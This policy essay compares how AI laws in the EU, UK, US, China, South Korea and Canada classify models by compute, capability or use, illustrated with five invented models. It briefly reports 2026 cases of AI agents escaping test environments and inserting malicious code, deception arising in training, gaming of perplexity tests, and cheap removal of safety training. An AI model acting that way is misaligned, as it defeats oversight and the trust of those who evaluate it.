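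Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This doesn't aim to make a model predict text better, so a company close to a perplexity limit could keep improving its model at programming or hacking without crossing the limit.

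Kaplan's objection seems right for a limit meant to hold back the most capable models. Like training compute, perplexity also takes no account of long reasoning or added tools. Gaming would be a particular problem if a company wanted its model to look less advanced than it was, because it is easier to make a model predict text badly than well. A regulator would at least have to choose the test passages, keep them secret, and test the model as it was before any later training.

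## Five models under every scheme, and the choice between capability and use

A model can belong to one government's strictest class and to no class at all elsewhere. Five invented models, all new to the market, show where this happens and why:

- **The flagship** is a closed general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its developer earns more than $500 million a year.
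- **The open model** is a language model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the largest Llama 3 model. Anyone can download its parameters.
- **The distilled model** is a small, closed language model that learned from the flagship's answers. Its own training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it has most of the flagship's hacking skill.
- **The genome model** learned from DNA sequences, took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and can propose changes to viruses.
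- **The ranking tool** is a small classifier that puts job applicants in order of suitability.

The table marks results that depend on how one counts compute (C), on the discretion of an official or assessor (D), or on a test or rule the government has not published (T).

| Scheme | Flagship | Open model | Distilled model | Genome model | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK diagram, 2023 | In scope | Out of scope | Probably out of scope (D) | In scope if dangerous (D) | Out of scope |
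| EU, uses | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself | High-risk |
| EU, models | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, unless rebutted (D) | General-purpose, perhaps systemic risk (C, D) | Neither tier | Neither tier |
| Canada, federal systems | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself | Level I to IV, if a department uses it |
| Biden's order, 2023–2025 | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable (C) | Reportable | Not reportable |
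| Trump's Order 14409 | Probably covered (T) | Excluded, by press accounts (T) | Perhaps covered (T) | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, New York, Illinois | Frontier model, heavier duties | Not covered | Not covered (C) | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korea | High-performance, on further conditions (D) | Neither tier | Neither tier (C) | Neither tier by itself | High-impact, if the effect is significant (D) |
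| China, filing rules | Filed if public and influential (D) | Filed if public and influential (D) | Filed if public and influential (D) | Probably not filed | Probably not filed |
| China, advisory grades | Depends on the application (D) | Depends on the application (D) | Depends on the application (D) | Depends on the application (D) | Depends on the application (D) |

Twenty of the fifty results carry a mark, and eight of those belong to the distilled model.

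### The surprising results

The open model is in the EU's upper tier because its training compute is nearly four times the threshold. The state laws and South Korea leave it out because it used only 38% of the compute they require. Its developer could try to get it out of the EU's tier by showing that newer models are far ahead. The European Commission considers test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and it expects the standard to rise over time. A developer whose claim succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. With an open model, such a change may happen on someone else's computer without the developer knowing.

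The European Commission accepts filters and similar safeguards as a way for the flagship's developer to meet the tier's duties, but not as a reason to exempt the model from the tier.

The distilled model's class in the EU depends on who made it. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider, including distillation, as part of the original model's life. If the flagship's own developer made the small model, it would presumably share the flagship's class. Any other company has to add up its own operations. It can leave out the compute used to train the flagship, but it must include the work of generating the flagship's answers if they are private, even those it threw away. Suppose the flagship uses 500 billion parameters for each token and wrote 6 trillion tokens of answers:

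2 × (500 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding the 5 × 10^24 for the small model's own training gives 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk. If the company publishes the answers, they no longer count, and the total falls to 5 × 10^24. This gives the company a reason to publish them, which is more dangerous because other people could then train models with the same hacking skill. The company might also escape the tier through an honest error, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and 9 × 10^24 would be close enough.

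Under the state laws, the distilled model could exceed the threshold only if officials added the flagship's training compute, which the definitions do not appear to require. New York once had a clause covering models that cost more than $5 million to distil. Training this one would cost about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, so the clause might not have covered it unless the price of the flagship's answers counted.

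Under Order 14409, size doesn't matter, so the distilled model could be a covered frontier model if it passes the classified test. But if its maker released the parameters, the reported framework would exclude it.

Only Biden's revoked order clearly places the genome model in a class. The model produces DNA sequences rather than language, images or video, so it fails the EU's test for a general-purpose model, as a weather model does.

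The ranking tool is by far the least capable of the five models, yet the EU, South Korea and Canada all have a class that covers it. If an employer used the flagship model to rank applicants, the EU would also classify that product as high-risk.

### Common features and differences

The schemes that sort models all have a top tier meant for a small number of models and some way of changing which models belong there. All but the British diagram have an entry test that can be measured or scored. The flagship reaches, or probably reaches, the top tier of every scheme. But the tiers are not interchangeable, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that "dual-use foundation model", "systemic risk" and "frontier model" are not synonyms. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025) compared rules in the EU, China, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US and found no unified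 approach to framing or assessing them.

| Scheme | When the line moves | Who knows the test | Who places a model | Open-weight models | Narrow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK diagram | With the leading models | No test | Officials | Included | Included if dangerous |
| EU upper tier | The definition follows the leading models, but the Commission must change the number | Everyone | The provider, or the Commission by designation | Included | Excluded |
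| State laws | When legislators amend them | Everyone | The developer | Included | Excluded |
| Order 14409 | When the NSA Director resets it | Selected officials | Officials | Excluded, by press accounts | Possibly included, if they can hack |
| South Korea | When the government amends the decree | Everyone, though other conditions need judgement | The company and the ministry | Included | Included if large enough |
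| China's grades | No fixed line | The factors are public, their weights are not fixed | The organisation planning the application | Included, but hard to grade | Included |

The European Commission can update its 10^25 threshold but has not yet done so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on plans to revise it. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, too many for the tier to remain small.

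Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the open model from the presumption and keep the flagship in. It would also remove any doubt about which side the distilled model falls on, since 1.1 × 10^25 would be far below the threshold. The law would then be more predictable for the company that made the distilled model, but the model would be just as skilled at hacking.

The American test also raises the question of who should decide. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes this as a move away from public-facing discussion of AI safety towards national security assessment. An agency that attacks and defends networks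 is well placed to judge the flagship, but it has no obvious advantage in judging the genome model, and the order does not require it to.

### The case for sorting by use

The ranking tool supports the UK government's view that risk mostly depends on context. It can deprive a job applicant of her livelihood, while a very similar program could rank sofas by likely sales and harm nobody. The same is true of the other models, since the genome model does no damage until somebody acts on what it proposes. But a government can classify a use only if it can find out what the use is. It can learn how the ranking tool is used from the employer's contract and the tool's advertised purpose, but someone who wants the genome model for an attack will not tell anyone.

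Another argument is that sector regulators know their own fields. The UK government thought narrow systems were more likely than general ones to fall within an existing regulator's remit. At the time, it was already working with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data protection authority on bias in AI, so two regulators had experience relevant to the ranking tool. Regulators can sometimes act against manufacturers as well as users. The UK's medicines regulator, for instance, can require a company to withdraw an unsafe device from the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution.

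The medicines regulator can therefore deal with a hospital product that runs on the flagship, but not with the flagship's use by banks and recruiters. The argument that existing regulators can handle narrow models seems doubtful for the genome model, because experience of approving vaccines does not necessarily prepare a regulator to test software for its usefulness to attackers.

Supporters of use-based rules also say they leave developers free to experiment and don't burden harmless applications. Under a pure use-based scheme, someone could use the flagship to plan menus without anyone writing a risk assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules leave that much freedom. They accept that impact assessments might be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide loans or claims, and the ranking tool is a similar case. But they worry that the rules also spread to minor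 steps before a decision. Under HB 1709, the Texas bill, an employer might have needed an assessment just for using a language model to help draft a job description.

The employer would also have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to respond by not adopting AI and others by leaving every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's finding that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people trying it in different ways. If Ding is right, a burden on thousands of users could do more economic damage than a larger burden on the flagship's developer.

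The EU's list is narrower than the Texas bill's and exempts some preparatory work, but it has drawn similar criticism. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes made in 2026 "more cosmetic than real". The ranking tool example gives this some support, since the tool's provider gained time but will eventually have to meet nearly the same duties. But she objects to how heavy the duties are, and a government could lighten them without giving up use-based categories.

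The least burdensome version of use-based regulation is to punish harm after it happens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says this should remain the main way to police illegal conduct, but gives an example of where it falls short. If AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, and the model's developer might face no consequences. If the frauds ran on the flagship, its developer could probably stop many of them at once by closing accounts or changing a filter. A duty on the developer would achieve much less if the frauds ran on the open model, because the criminals would have their own copies.

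### The case for sorting by capability

The UK government preferred use-based rules for most AI, but it also made one of the main arguments against relying on them alone, which is that a flaw in a general-purpose model affects every product built on it. Fixing the flagship once could help all its customers, but a fix to the open model helps only the firms that download the new version.

The argument depends on how many people rely on a model as well as on its capability, because wider use spreads a flaw further. If 3,000 employers bought the ranking tool, one flaw could get the same applicant rejected 3,000 times, even though the tool can do only one thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests using the number of commercial users as a threshold to identify models that many businesses depend on. The EU's upper tier has a similar criterion, but it applies only to general-purpose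 models.

The UK government also noted that organisations using a model may be poorly placed to identify its risks. This is clearest for the flagship, whose customers see only its answers. Users of the open model can download it and run any test they like, though they still can't find a bias just by reading its billions of parameters. The maker of the ranking tool trained it and has the data, so this concern is no reason to look further up the supply chain in that case.

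For the open model, the original developer may not know what its customers are using either. Toh and Jain argue that testing an open model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. If the developer had to test the open model before release, the results would apply to the version it published, but they would apply to a version a fraudster was running a month later only to the extent that the tests included such changes.

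Misuse is the strongest reason for classifying models by capability. A thief who uses the flagship to break into a bank has no declared purpose for a law to classify. The theft is already a crime, but theft law doesn't make the developer check the model for that ability beforehand. Toh and Jain therefore propose that a model's stated purpose should never lower the tier its capability requires. Under that rule, the distilled model would stay in a high tier even if its maker sold it only as a tutor for programming students.

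That rule still requires someone to discover the capability. A class defined by training compute includes the flagship but excludes the distilled model, which can do much of the same damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a system that runs dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each working on part of a task. No single-model threshold handles this case well. Two hundred copies of the distilled model might be more dangerous than one copy of the flagship, but running more copies adds no training compute.

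The remaining argument is that some harm happens before anyone deploys a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some of the most worrying risks, such as deception, to arise during training. Events in 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test, strengthened the argument. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with that summer's cases of agents escaping their environments and inserting malicious code.

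Of the five models, only the flagship seems likely to cause serious trouble in its developer's own laboratory, when it would not yet appear on a list of product uses. A capability test might not help either. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until it ends. The argument therefore supports classifying models by forecast training compute more than by test scores. The flagship's developer knows that it plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations before it knows whether the model will be able to hack computer systems.

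A use-based law can still cover some uses of a model before its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on financial markets. Financial rules could apply to the trading whether or not the model was on sale, though they would not apply to the model's escape from a test.

### Holding both kinds at once

Judging by the five models, a government has to classify both models and uses, because a scheme based only on use would have no class for the flagship and one based only on capability would have none for the ranking tool. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, recommends rules for frontier AI that complement rules for particular uses. The frontier rules would start with a compute threshold and might later take account of a model's training data, its number of users and any dangerous capabilities.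 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches a similar conclusion, but ties the method of classification to the purpose of the rule. Officials could classify companies by how their models perform on tests of the relevant skill if the aim is to discourage misuse, or look at systems that influence hiring and housing decisions if the aim is to protect people's chances of a job or a home.

On this view, governments can use both kinds of category together, because they prevent different harms. The EU comes closest to putting this view into law. If a software firm builds a ranking product on the flagship, the flagship's developer must test for systemic risks, the software firm must manage the risks of ranking applicants, and the employer must supervise the result. These duties sometimes overlap, as when a bias in the flagship affects applicants, but each falls on the company best able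 to carry it out.

A company that develops both a model and a product built on it has duties for each. If the flagship's developer sold its own ranking product, it would have to document both and follow different guidance for each. This is inefficient, but a company that can afford to train the flagship can afford the extra paperwork. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026, after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Model providers have a code of practice that can help them demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives them a legal presumption of compliance.

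The burden is more serious for a small firm that builds a ranking product on the open model. The firm takes on all the duties for a high-risk system, and it may get no help from the model's developer if the developer has ruled out high-risk uses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of proposals for governing AI after training, describes an idea from O'Keefe and Frazier that might help. They would bring a rule into force only once AI could do enough of the compliance work to make compliance affordable. This would spare the small firm a burden it couldn't afford, but job applicants would have to wait for the rule's protection.

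Officials who combine the categories still face difficult choices within each one, including whether the open model belongs above the compute threshold and which preparatory tasks belong on the list of uses. A country acting alone faces another problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict British rules might deny people the technology without doing much to reduce risk worldwide.

Some models are in neither category. The genome model is too narrow for the EU's model tiers, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include designing viruses. Toh and Jain would close this gap by putting biological design models in a higher tier. Their scheme has the opposite weakness, because its list of high-consequence fields includes defence, aviation and financial markets but not employment. The ranking tool might therefore be in a low tier even if it treated thousands of applicants unfairly.

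The EU would not need a new law to regulate the distilled model. It is general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP, provided officials found out what it could do. The Commission has no such power over the genome model. Legislators would first have to extend the model tiers to narrow models or add the relevant biological work to the list of uses, and an attacker would be unlikely to declare that use.
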